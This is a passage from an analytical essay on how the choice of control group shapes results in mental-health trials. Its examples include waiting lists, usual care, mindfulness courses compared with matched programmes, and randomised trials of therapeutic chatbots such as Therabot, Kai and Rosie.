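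Caldwell, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, applied the same approach to 90 trials of school programmes that use CBT methods to prevent anxiety and depression. Some programmes were for whole classes, and others targeted pupils who were at higher risk or already had some symptoms. In the targeted programmes, pupils who got no intervention ended up less anxious than pupils on a waiting list, by 0.37 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.66). CBT appeared to reduce anxiety by 0.33 standard deviations when compared with a waiting list, but not when compared with no intervention.

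The result for depression is much weaker. The gap between no intervention and waiting was 0.17, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.57, so waiting could have been harmful, harmless or mildly helpful. In the whole-class programmes, the type of control made no detectable difference. That would make sense if waiting affects only people who want help, since pupils in an ordinary class may not know that their school is on a list. But Caldwell and colleagues warn that they probably had too few trials to detect such differences reliably, with an average of six study arms behind each direct comparison. They also warn that they made many comparisons without correcting for it, so the anxiety result might be due to chance.

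### How waiting might hold people back

Researchers most often cite an explanation from the psychologists Miller and Rollnick, who suggested that people on a waiting list wait because they think they are supposed to. People can't choose how long their low mood lasts, but they can easily put off calling a doctor, seeing friends or taking up running until the promised help arrives. Expecting a treatment soon may also keep people from looking for another one.

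Disappointment could have a similar effect. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, use the term "resentful demoralization" to describe participants who make less effort themselves because they are annoyed or dejected at not getting the help they came for. This effect may not be worse on a waiting list than in other control groups, though. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that people on a waiting list may be less disappointed than people assigned to usual care, because they will get the treatment later.

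Waiting might even help some people. *Methodological Aspects in Randomized Clinical Trials of Nutritional Interventions* mentions studies in which people on waiting lists for weight-loss programmes lost weight while they waited. In such cases, a waiting list would make the treatment look less effective than it is.

In *Reactions to being allocated to a waiting list control group*, Gunnarsson, McCambridge and Bendtsen (2023) surveyed Swedish adults who had looked online for help to drink less and had to wait four months for a digital support tool. Of the 1,066 people in the control group, 572 answered. Of these, 42% first felt frustrated, irritated or disappointed. But 55% said they had decided to cut down anyway, and 16% said they had found other support. Another 17% carried on drinking as usual until they could get the tool, and 11% gave up on drinking less. People in these last two groups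 were drinking markedly more at the four-month follow-up than those who had decided to cut down.

Postponing does happen, but only in a minority. Suppose the same 28% of a waiting list for a mood app postponed or gave up, and each lost the whole 2-point improvement on the PHQ-9 that they would otherwise have had. The group's average improvement would then be 0.56 points smaller, or about 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than half of the 0.27 difference between waiting-list and usual-care groups in psychotherapy trials. This estimate is probably too high, because some of these people would have put things off without a waiting list. The heavy drinkers may also have picked "I gave up" four months later to describe how things had turned out, regardless of what they had decided at the time.

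### Experiments on being told to wait

A cleaner way to measure the effect of waiting is to give everybody the same help and tell only half of them that they are waiting. Cunningham and colleagues did this with 185 problem drinkers who answered newspaper advertisements in Toronto. They gave every participant a personalised report on their drinking. They told half the participants that the report was the intervention, and the other half that the intervention would come in four weeks and the report was information for the meantime.

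After four weeks, 157 people answered the follow-up questionnaire. The two groups didn't differ on any of the three outcomes Cunningham and colleagues had planned to analyse: drinks per week, the largest number of drinks on one occasion, and the score on a short drinking scale. They did differ on a fourth outcome the researchers added later. Among those who thought they had received the intervention, 27.6% were drinking within Canadian safety guidelines, compared with 13.6% of those who thought they were waiting.

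Among people who had already started to do something about their drinking when they joined, those who thought they had received the intervention went from 32.6 drinks a week to 14.5, and those who thought they were waiting went from 35.5 to 21.4. What people were told made almost no difference among those who were less ready to change. One would expect this pattern if waiting lists interrupt people who are about to change. The ready-to-change group on the waiting list still cut down by about 14 drinks a week, so being told they were waiting seems to have slowed them only a little, if it had any effect, although Cunningham and colleagues write that change "was arrested" in this group. The result was borderline (p = 0.05) and came from 73 people.

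Bendtsen and colleagues then planned a much larger version among people who had searched online for help with their drinking. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption (2024)* reports the results. The researchers randomised 3,388 people and gave them all immediate access to the same digital material, but told half that they would have to wait a month for it. Those who knew they had the intervention drank about 5% less at follow-up than those who believed they were waiting, but the 95% interval runs from 17% less to 8% more. The researchers found no strong evidence of an effect, and put the probability of any effect in the expected direction at 79%.

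Only 954 of the 3,388 participants (28%) supplied follow-up data, so the trial is inconclusive. Its results still make a large effect unlikely in this setting, unless the people who dropped out reacted very differently from those who stayed. It is also unclear how similar other settings are. Bendtsen and colleagues thought the effect might be smaller online than face to face, although people who seek out a trial themselves may also have higher hopes and so be more disappointed.

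Both experiments compare people told they are getting the intervention with people told they are waiting, so a difference could arise because the first message raises people's hopes or because the second holds them back. This ambiguity matters for the claim that waiting is harmful, but not for judging how much a waiting-list trial exaggerates the effect of a tool's content, since participants in such a trial are given the same two messages. Testing whether waiting is harmful would require a group that gets the same material with no mention of an intervention, now or later.

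*Effects of a drinking motives and readiness to change tailored digital alcohol intervention*, a trial protocol, describes a control group whose members do not know they are waiting. The researchers plan to compare this group with the control group of an earlier trial, whose members knew they were waiting. The two groups took part at different times and participants were not randomised between them, so the comparison will give only a rough estimate of the bias.

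There is strong evidence that therapies look better against waiting lists than against usual care. The evidence that waiting makes people worse than they would have been if offered nothing is suggestive at best. The experiments all concern alcohol, and people can consciously put off cutting down on drinking, so waiting might, if anything, matter more there than for low mood.

### Therabot

Therabot is a generative chatbot that Dartmouth College built to treat mental health problems. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them access for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the Therabot group did better than the waiting-list group on all three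 kinds of symptoms.

News coverage tended to lead with how much the users improved. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, for example, reports a 51% reduction in symptoms for users with major depression. That figure compares users' symptoms before and after treatment, without subtracting the control group's improvement. At eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot's users and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. People with no access to the chatbot therefore improved just over half as much as its users. The 3.7-point difference is still a large benefit, nearly twice the smallest change that patients notice.

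The trial can't show how much of this benefit comes from the therapeutic techniques and how much from company, hope or some effect that waiting had on the control group. Heinz and colleagues intended Therabot to work through more than technique. Psychiatric News quotes them as seeing promise in chatbots that combine evidence-based techniques with "important nonspecific factors contributing to psychotherapy outcomes". Clinicians also monitored Therabot's responses during the study, so the trial compares a supervised chatbot now with access later. It supports the claim that people with depression are better off with supervised Therabot than on its waiting list, but it doesn't show that Therabot is better than another chatbot or that it would do as well without supervision.

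### Kai

A much larger trial tested Kai, a chatbot that combines exercises from CBT and several related therapies with open-ended conversation. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomised 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waiting list (328). Kai's users scored 1.99 points better on the PHQ-9 than the waiting-list group (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 2.63). On the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, they scored 2.15 points better than the waiting-list group and 2.17 points better than the students in group therapy.

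*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), by the same team, gives the averages for each group. It covers 977 students in a trial of the same design and presumably overlaps heavily with the first paper.

| | PHQ-9 at start | PHQ-9 at 12 weeks | GAD-7 at start | GAD-7 at 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 7.47 | 8.65 |
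| Waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 7.50 | 8.66 |

Control groups usually improve, as in the digital trials pooled by Tong and colleagues, but the waiting list in the Kai trial worsened by 0.99 points on the PHQ-9. Kai's users improved by 0.92 points, so slightly more than half of the 1.91-point difference between the groups is a decline that Kai's users avoided.

Waiting probably didn't cause the rise in anxiety on the waiting list, because anxiety rose by as much among students in group therapy. Something that affected all the students seems a likelier cause, such as exams or the war with Iran in June 2025, which fell within the study period. The depression scores are harder to interpret. They rose on the waiting list and fell slightly in the therapy groups, which could mean that group therapy helped a little, that waiting hurt a little, or both.

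If a shared shock was to blame, the waiting list was a good control. A single-arm study of Kai would have found an improvement of only 0.9 PHQ-9 points. Tong and colleagues' control groups with mild symptoms improved by about 1.2 points over a similar period, so researchers might have concluded that the chatbot was useless. They needed a control group that went through the same spring and summer without Kai to show that its users had done comparatively well.

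The waiting list also helps readers interpret the comparison with group therapy, because it shows whether the therapy itself had an effect. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* opens with the finding that students responded better to Kai than to in-person therapy. But for anxiety, the therapy groups did no better than the waiting list, so Kai beat a treatment that had no detectable effect. The groups met for 90 minutes a week and had 20 students each, which is large for group therapy, according to ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the trial's registry entry. For depression, where group therapy did beat the waiting list, Kai's lead over it was 0.65 points and not significant by the study's stricter threshold.

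The trial has weaknesses that a different control group wouldn't fix. All outcomes are self-reported, and the students knew which group they were in. The registry entry lists the outcome assessor as blinded, but that doesn't help much when participants rate themselves. The students received course credit for taking part. The registration is dated 12 May 2025, two days after the enrolment date in the entry and six weeks after the start date in the paper, so it wasn't prospective. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, as HCPLive notes in an interview with her.

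Drop-out mainly affects the later results. Three months after the programme ended, 629 of the 977 students (64%) were still responding. Losses were about equal across the groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but different kinds of students may have left each group. Among those who stayed, Kai's users still scored 1.8 points better on depression than the waiting list. Use of Kai also held up better than use of Ash. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that 61% of users were still active through week 12, with an average of 83 minutes a week.

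### How much to take off

Subtracting about 0.3 standard deviations from each waiting-list result is more useful as a stress test than as a correction. In psychotherapy trials, usual-care groups improve by 0.27 standard deviations more than waiting-list groups, which is about 1.4 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 5. If Therabot's waiting-list group had improved by that much more, Therabot's advantage would have shrunk from 3.7 points to 2.3, which patients would still notice. The same adjustment would reduce Kai's advantage from about 2 points to 0.6, too little for most patients to notice.

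The 0.27 is less convincing as an actual correction, because it includes any benefit from usual care, which varies from trial to trial, and many chatbot users have no other care. The Kai trial excluded students who were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, and according to Fierce Healthcare none of Therabot's participants were taking medication for their conditions. For such people, the realistic alternative to the chatbot is to carry on alone. The right discount is then the difference between waiting and carrying on alone, which could be anywhere from zero to roughly the 0.37 that Caldwell and colleagues found for anxious pupils.

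### Where people really do wait

As Bendtsen and colleagues argue, a waiting list is the real alternative to a treatment only where people would otherwise be on one.

Public services often have more patients than their therapists can treat, so many people do have to wait. A lottery is then a fair way to allocate early places, and it also creates a randomised trial. Gunnarsson and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of waiting lists, accept them in this situation, provided that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. If waiting makes patients put off other efforts to get better, the queue does them real harm, which a health service would remove by shortening the queue.

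*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial that recruited people in London who were already waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service, and gave two-thirds of them a chatbot called Wysa in the meantime. Everyone was in the same real queue for therapy, so the wait should have affected both groups in much the same way. Depression scores fell by about 2.6 points in both groups. But the trial randomised only 76 people and lost 30 of them, so with a standard deviation of around 5, it could easily have missed a true benefit of 3 points.

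People can download most AI companion tools immediately, and trial participants told to wait for one product can use another. The wait exists only because the researchers created it, and users outside the trial don't have to choose between getting the chatbot now and getting it in three months.

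## Usual care as a comparator: the case of mindfulness-based programmes

A usual-care control avoids the artificial wait. People in the control group carry on with whatever help they would ordinarily get, and people in the treatment group get the new treatment on top of that. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested mindfulness courses against usual care, waiting lists and other courses of the same length. These trials give a good idea of how much of a benefit disappears when the control group also takes a course.

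### What usual care contains

Williams, Crane and colleagues (2013), in *Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Preventing Relapse in Recurrent Depression*, tracked what their usual-care group received. They recruited 274 people in Oxford and North Wales who had been through at least three episodes of depression but were well when they joined. Everyone could keep taking medication and seeing doctors and therapists as before. Some participants also got one of two courses, and 53 of those followed up got usual care alone.

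Over the follow-up period, 21% of the usual-care group received a new antidepressant prescription, 11% saw a psychiatrist or psychiatric nurse about their depression, and 21% saw a counsellor, psychologist or psychotherapist at least once. These figures add up to 53%, so at least 47% of the group had none of the three. For many participants, then, usual care meant at most continuing medication they were already taking.

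Several of the researchers' decisions affected these numbers. They excluded anyone who was having therapy or counselling more than once a month, which removed the people getting the most care. They told each participant's family doctor which group the patient was in. They also gave the usual-care group an interview, which ordinary patients don't get, in which a therapist or recruiter stressed the importance of seeking help when needed. In a trial with different entry rules, or in a country where patients pay for their own therapy, "usual care" would mean something different.

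At the other extreme, usual care can mean no intervention at all. Galante, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Mindfulness-based programmes for mental health promotion in adults in nonclinical settings*, list a trial of Thai nursing students in which the control group got "support as usual", and they count this as no intervention.

Usual care can also differ between the arms of a trial. People who don't get the course may look for help elsewhere, and their doctors may prescribe more. In the Williams trial, 21% of the usual-care group got a new antidepressant, compared with 18% and 13% in the two course groups, though these differences weren't statistically significant. If a control group does get extra help, the trial will show a smaller benefit from the course than it would if the control group had no extra help.

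### What the courses add besides mindfulness

Mindfulness here means deliberately paying attention to the present moment without judging it. Mindfulness-based stress reduction (MBSR) teaches this through yoga, walking, and meditation on the breath and body. The version described in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Mindfulness Meditation and Exercise* lasts eight weeks, with a weekly two-and-a-half-hour group session, 45 minutes of daily home practice and a one-day retreat.

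Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy (MBCT) combines similar training with parts of CBT. It was originally designed to prevent relapse in people who have recovered from depression. According to *Accessibility and implementation in UK services*, teachers run it over eight weeks in classes of 8 to 15 people, who learn to recognise the habits of thought that tend to bring depression back and to respond to them differently.

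Someone who does all of the MBSR course spends 20 hours in class and 42 hours practising at home, plus the retreat. Someone in a usual-care group spends none of that time. If both groups otherwise get the same care, the difference between them at the end is made up of

mindfulness training + company of the group + attention from the teacher + a daily routine + hope of benefit

With a usual-care control, the measured benefit includes all five of these. The company of other people may matter a lot to someone who is depressed and rarely goes out. Setting aside 45 minutes a day might help regardless of how the person spends them. And people who volunteer for a mindfulness trial presumably hope it will help, so those who don't get the course may be disappointed, much as people on a waiting list are.

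### Benefits against weaker and stronger controls

If these other ingredients produce much of the benefit, mindfulness courses should show a smaller advantage over control groups that also receive them. Three meta-analyses sorted trials by type of control, so their results can be used to check this.

Goldberg, Tucker and colleagues (2018), in *Mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, pooled 142 samples of patients with a wide range of disorders and looked at the main symptoms of each. *Empirical support for mindfulness-based interventions for common psychiatric disorders* pooled 19 trials among people who were currently ill. Galante and colleagues covered 136 trials outside clinics, among students, employees, carers and others. The figures below from Galante and colleagues are for participants' depression scores one to six months after the course.

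| Control group | Patients, all disorders | Currently ill patients, common disorders | Adults outside clinics, depression only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.55 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Minimal treatment | 0.37 | – | – |
| Usual care | – | 0.40 | – |
| Placebo or non-specific activity | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Another active treatment | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Established treatment | 0.00 | – | – |

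The figures are all standardised mean differences, and positive ones favour mindfulness. In the last column, "no treatment" includes waiting lists. A non-specific activity provides things like a teacher's attention but isn't expected to improve mood in any way of its own. "Another active treatment" has ingredients that are supposed to help, and in the middle column it includes established treatments.

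The benefit gets smaller down every column, but the share that depends on non-specific features differs between columns. Replacing a no-treatment control with a non-specific one reduces the benefit by a little over a third in the first column, 84% in the second and 13% in the third. The reduction also varies by outcome within the work of Galante and colleagues, where the benefit for general distress fell by nearly 70%, from 0.45 to 0.14.

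The 13% is the least certain of these shares. Only six trials compared the effects of mindfulness and a non-specific activity on depression, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.46 runs from 0.10 to 0.81. The result also lost statistical significance in several of the checks Galante and colleagues ran with other assumptions. Their prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, runs from a benefit of 1.57 to a harm of 0.66.

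Usual care appears separately only in the middle column, where mindfulness has an advantage of 0.40 over it. That is well below the advantage over no treatment and more than double the advantage over placebo. The gap of 0.67 between no treatment and usual care is twice the gap that Cuijpers and colleagues found between waiting lists and usual care in psychotherapy trials. But the 0.67 figure could be far off, because only 19 trials were divided among four kinds of control.

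These comparisons have the same problem as the psychotherapy data, because nobody randomly assigned the trials to a type of control group. Researchers who build a good control may also conceal the allocation better and lose fewer participants. In the 19 trials of currently ill patients, those with better methods found smaller benefits.

Galante and colleagues partly separated the influence of poor methods from that of weak controls by dropping the trials with the most sources of bias, about half the total. The benefit for depression then fell from 0.53 to 0.24 compared with no intervention, but stayed at 0.46 compared with non-specific activities. Mindfulness is unlikely to have a larger advantage over another activity than over no intervention, and the intervals are wide enough for the difference to be chance. Still, the fall to 0.24 suggests that poor methods exaggerated the benefit at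 least as much as weak controls did.

Further evidence suggests that the benefit does not simply disappear with better controls. At follow-up, Goldberg and colleagues found an advantage of 0.50 over no treatment and 0.52 over non-specific controls, so the gap between the two had closed. The benefit of company and attention may fade once the classes end, while the skills last. The follow-up data may also come from a different set of trials. *Advancing the Study of Mindfulness-Based Interventions in Relation to Psychological Health* notes that some meta-analyses find no systematic difference between trials with active controls and trials with passive ones, but it also says that many benefits seen in weaker designs disappear against active controls.

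The broadest overview, *The Empirical Status of Mindfulness-Based Interventions*, supports the second of these statements. It collected 160 effect sizes from 44 meta-analyses, covering 336 trials and 30,483 participants, and excluded effect sizes that mixed passive and active controls. The courses beat passive controls for most populations and outcomes, with effect sizes between 0.10 and 0.89. Their advantage over active controls was typically smaller and less often significant. Some of the non-significant results may only reflect a lack of data, since even meta-analyses may have too little statistical power for comparisons with active controls, according to the paper.

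So weak controls did inflate the estimated benefit of mindfulness itself. How much they inflated it is much less clear, and a correction based on one kind of patient or outcome may be badly wrong for another.

### A course built to be the control

Averages over many trials combine different kinds of controls. One trial might use a reading group and another a relaxation class. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and the US National Institutes of Health designed a standard control specifically for mindfulness courses, the Health Enhancement Program (HEP), which has its own manual.

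HEP's designers started from the parts of MBSR that might help people but aren't specific to mindfulness. *The Effect of Mindfulness Meditation on Impulsivity and its Neurobiological Correlates* lists a supportive group, an expert teacher and activities that people believe are good for them. HEP provides all three and has four parts: physical activity such as walking, exercises for balance and core strength, nutrition education, and music therapy. The exercise is a sensible match for the walking and yoga in MBSR. In *Slower respiration rate is associated with higher self-reported well-being after wellness training*, certified and experienced instructors taught both courses through the same university programme.

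Trials in depression also match the workload. In *Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy (MBCT) versus the health-enhancement program (HEP)*, a protocol for people whose depression had not responded to treatment, both courses have eight weekly classes of two and a quarter hours and 45 minutes of homework six days a week. That comes to 18 hours of class and 36 hours of homework per course. The comparison therefore controls for the daily routine and the time, as well as the group and the teacher.

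A matched course can also keep participants from knowing which treatment the researchers hope will work better. *A randomized clinical trial of mindfulness training versus a health promotion program* describes its comparison of MBSR with a similar health course as double-blind. In a usual-care trial, participants can tell which group they are in by whether they are attending classes.

Teachers are harder to match. If different people teach the two courses, one group may teach better. In *Brief Mindfulness Intervention vs. Health Enhancement Program for Patients Undergoing Dialysis*, the same person taught both programmes at each site. But both instructors were trained mindfulness teachers, one with more than seven years of personal practice, and they might have taught meditation with more conviction than nutrition. Only a rating of the teaching, or of how credible participants found each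 course, would show whether this happened.

HEP probably also has some benefit of its own. *Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy vs. a health enhancement program*, a protocol for a trial in older adults, says that HEP controls for behavioural activation, among other things. Behavioural activation is itself a treatment for depression, so a comparison with HEP removes more than the effects of attention and hope from the measured benefit. Better results from a mindfulness course than from HEP are good evidence for mindfulness training, but equal results may mean that both helped.

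*Relapse Prevention in Major Depressive Disorder* (Shallcross, Gross and Visvanathan, 2015) reports a trial that assigned 92 people who had recovered from depression, but still had some symptoms, to MBCT or to an active control with the same structure. The control accounted for factors such as contact with a course leader and support from the group. MBCT did about as well as the control at preventing relapse. Because there was no usual-care group, the trial can't show whether both courses protected people or neither did. With about 46 people in each group, it could also have missed a worthwhile difference.

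### Taking the meditation out

Williams and colleagues compared MBCT with usual care and with a course called cognitive psychological education, which they made by removing the meditation from MBCT and keeping nearly everything else. *Staying well after depression*, the trial's protocol, calls this a "dismantling" design. The design was meant to show what meditation adds to a course that participants would find as plausible as MBCT.

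The same four therapists taught both courses, each with eight weekly two-hour classes and further classes six weeks and six months later. People in the education course, which served as the control, learned how depression returns, how to spot their own warning signs and why it helps to stop brooding. At the start of the second class, participants rated how sensible their course seemed, how confident they were that it would prevent depression, and whether they would recommend it. Expectations of the two courses were similar. The education course scored 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 10 higher on all three scales, but none of the differences was significant.

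Williams and colleagues deliberately left homework unequal. People in the education course had about two hours of it in total, because they had no meditation to practise. The researchers argued that adding other homework would have made it impossible to tell what meditation contributed. But leaving it unequal meant that any advantage for MBCT could have come from meditating or simply from doing something every day.

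Interviewers who didn't know which group participants were in asked them about relapses over the following 12 months. This is a better safeguard than most mindfulness trials have. Participants could still bias their answers, but the interviewers' expectations were less likely to affect the result.

The results are hazard ratios, which compare how fast people relapse in two groups. A ratio of 0.69 means that, at any given time, people still well in one group relapse at 69% of the rate in the other.

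| Comparison | All participants | More severe childhood trauma |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT against usual care | 0.69 (0.42 to 1.12) | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.87) |
| MBCT against education | 0.88 (0.58 to 1.35) | 0.61 (0.34 to 1.09) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Across all participants, neither comparison was statistically significant.

Hazard ratios multiply, so dividing 0.69 by 0.88 gives a hazard ratio of roughly 0.78 for the education course against usual care. On these numbers, the classes without meditation cut the relapse rate by 22%, and adding meditation cut the remaining rate by 12%. Most of the apparent benefit of MBCT would then come from things that a usual-care comparison can't separate from meditation. This fits the pattern in the meta-analyses, and here randomisation made the groups comparable. But the intervals are wide enough that meditation might have cut the relapse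 rate by 42% or raised it by 35%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an 18-percentage-point difference in relapse between the courses, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

Among people whose childhood trauma was more severe than the median, the same division gives about 0.70 for the education course, a 30% reduction. Meditation would then cut the remaining rate by another 39%. In this group MBCT clearly beat usual care, but its advantage over the education course still wasn't significant. People below the median showed no such differences.

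Subgroup results often turn out to be flukes, and Williams and colleagues tested several characteristics besides trauma. But earlier research gives the trauma result some support. In the first two trials of MBCT, the programme helped people with three or more past episodes and seemed to increase the risk of relapse in those with only two. The people with more episodes also reported more adversity in childhood. Meditation may well add something for the most vulnerable patients. A trial that recruited only such patients and used the education course as the control would test this.

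The education course included the same psychological teaching from CBT as MBCT, and Williams and colleagues expected it to work to some extent, so it wasn't a placebo. MBCT's small advantage over it therefore provides very little evidence about whether MBCT is worth having.

### Inflated, or a correct answer to another question

Suppose a health service now gives people who have recovered from depression a prescription and a number to call if they get worse, and is considering adding mindfulness-based cognitive therapy (MBCT). It needs to know how many fewer people would relapse if it did. The effects of the group, the teacher and the hope of benefit should all count towards that estimate, because patients will get them along with the meditation.

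*Accessibility and implementation in UK services* cites a meta-analysis of six trials with 593 people that found MBCT reduced the risk of relapse by 34% compared with usual care or placebo. If 60 in every 100 patients would otherwise relapse, about 40 would relapse with MBCT. That is a large benefit, whatever produces it. It would be no smaller if the education course did nearly as well, because whether MBCT is better than usual care is a separate question from whether it is better than the course.

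The second question does matter if the service could get the same benefit more cheaply. But an education course would need a similar room, similar teachers and the same number of classes, so it may save little money. Patients would spend much less time on homework, which might be reason enough to prefer the course.

Usual care is also a natural comparison for patients who are still depressed after a course of talking therapy and whose service has nothing further to offer. The evidence that MBCT helps here is reasonably encouraging. Goldberg, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy for the treatment of current depressive symptoms*, conclude that it seems to work for people who are currently depressed, at least by the end of the course, though few trials looked at the longer term. *Comparing the efficacy of mindfulness based therapy* (2023) found that mindfulness-based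 therapy and CBT were equally good for current depression in adults, but did not establish whether they work in different ways or through what they have in common.

The figure from a usual-care trial is inflated when someone uses it to support a claim about meditation. For example, the developers of a mindfulness app without a class or a teacher can't claim the 34% reduction from MBCT, since part of it may depend on the class and the teacher. The same applies to a chatbot that takes its exercises from a successful group therapy.

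Even with usual care as a realistic comparator, a trial can overstate how much a programme would add to a service's existing care. Participants know which group they are in, which can affect how they rate themselves, and nearly all the trials that Galante and colleagues reviewed relied on such ratings. Researchers' enthusiasm for the course they are testing can also inflate the result, and Galante and colleagues could rule out strong loyalty to the course in only 7 of 136 trials.

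The measured benefit also depends on when and where a trial is run. Against passive controls, mindfulness courses reduced depression by 0.24 in US trials and 0.93 elsewhere, and differences in the number of serious sources of bias didn't explain the gap. Galante and colleagues suggest that mindfulness is less of a novelty in the US than in other countries. They also point out that people in control groups can learn mindfulness outside the trial, which shrinks the measured benefit. Where many people already meditate, usual care includes some of the treatment, just as it will include some chatbot use in trials of AI companion tools.

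### Rosie and the book club

A recent chatbot trial shows that a control group's label can be very different from what its members received. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the trial, by Norell and colleagues, of a generative version of Rosie, an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. The 400 participants were from racial and ethnic minority groups in the US, and all were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and the other half, the control group, joined a children's book club.

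The book club sent its members a children's book every month, and they could contact the study staff. Gallagher calls it an active control. A copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah labels the group "no intervention", although the entry says members were expected to read the books with their babies, or by themselves if still pregnant. In a meta-analysis, a reviewer who relied on the registry could group Rosie's result with waiting-list comparisons, while one who relied on the published report would group it with active-control comparisons.

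After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the book club (95% confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher). On the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire, it scored 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). Neither difference was statistically significant. These results make an average benefit of 2 PHQ-9 points, about the smallest that patients notice, very unlikely in this population.

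Norell and colleagues suggest that the control condition may have reduced the difference between the groups. It may have done so a little, since a monthly parcel and a reason to sit down with the baby are pleasant. But to hide a benefit of 2 points, the children's books would have had to lower depression scores by about the same amount a year after people joined, which seems unlikely.

Low scores at the start are a better explanation. The median PHQ-9 score was 3 out of 27, so half the participants could have improved by 3 points at most. A trial with a waiting-list control would have had the same problem. The trial provides much less evidence about people who were actually depressed. At 12 months, moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group, but the interval ran from 0.70 to 2.36, so the result is compatible with either a useful reduction or a worrying increase.

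Rosie was also a different sort of tool from Therabot, which treats depression and clearly outperformed a waiting list. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a report on the pilot study, describes an app meant to give new mothers timely and accurate health information. Any effect on mood would probably have come from mothers worrying less about their baby's health. Therabot's users had clinically significant symptoms, and its trial was much shorter. The trials differed in so many ways that we can't attribute their different results to the comparators, a book club for Rosie and a waiting list for Therabot.

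The engagement figures also need careful interpretation. In the Rosie group, 187 people (98.4%) asked at least one question, but they earned 50 cents per question, up to $45. Those who used Rosie more had GAD-7 scores 1.63 points higher than those who used it less. Perhaps the answers made people anxious, or anxious people had more to ask. Norell and colleagues didn't randomise how much people used Rosie, so they draw no conclusion about cause.

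One result went against the chatbot. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more pregnancy complications at 12 months (95% confidence interval 2% to 92%), although the analyses that used all the time points didn't show this difference. It may be chance. Norell and colleagues also suggest that Rosie's users may have become more aware of their symptoms. Someone who has spent months asking a chatbot about swelling and blood pressure may recognise a complication that a member of a book club wouldn't think to report.

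## Expectation, attention and feeling understood

Comparing a mindfulness course with another course of the same length controls for hope, routine, attention and company together, so it can't show which of them helped. An AI companion tool has no classroom, but it can still give users hope, a daily habit and the feeling of being understood. To separate these causes, researchers need experiments that vary one at a time, and they have run only a few with conversational tools.

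### Expectancy

Users often form a belief about a tool from advertisements, news stories or friends before they open it. The tool can strengthen that belief with an apt reply to the first message, a convincing explanation of its exercises or a chart of the user's improving mood.

Researchers often measure expectancy with the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire (CEQ), which has six questions. Three are about the treatment's credibility, such as how logical it seems, and three are about how much improvement the person expects.

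*Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo Mental Health* (Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to raise these scores with an app that contained nothing helpful. In 2015, the researchers had 132 healthy people, mostly psychology students in Basel, watch a two-minute video every day for 20 days. The video either showed plain green or played a sound supposedly too soft to hear. The researchers told some participants beforehand that green light and inaudible tones act on brain regions involved in unpleasant emotions. On five days, participants also photographed their faces before and after the video. The app then showed some of them a fake analysis of the photographs, which reported that their mood and stress had improved.

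The table gives the median credibility scores, which can range from 3 to 27.

| What participants were told | Before the start | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The videos should help, and your mood has improved | 16 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| The videos should help | 16 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Your mood has improved | 16 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Neither | 15 | 12.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

Credibility and expectancy fell in every group, but most slowly in the groups that got both messages or neither. A promise that nothing seems to confirm may disappoint people, and good news without an explanation may make them suspicious. Stalujanis and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too weak and the videos too monotonous.

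Much of the fall in credibility came by the end of the first day, so a rating taken before people start using a tool may poorly predict what they believe three weeks later. The paper doesn't report whether belief affected mood, and the researchers call testing this the necessary next step. They also suggest giving people an inert app until any placebo effect has worn off before starting the real treatment.

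Conversational tools complicate trials because users' beliefs about a tool can change what it says to them. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Half used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, and half used a version of ELIZA. The researchers told each person that the chatbot cared about them, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive them.

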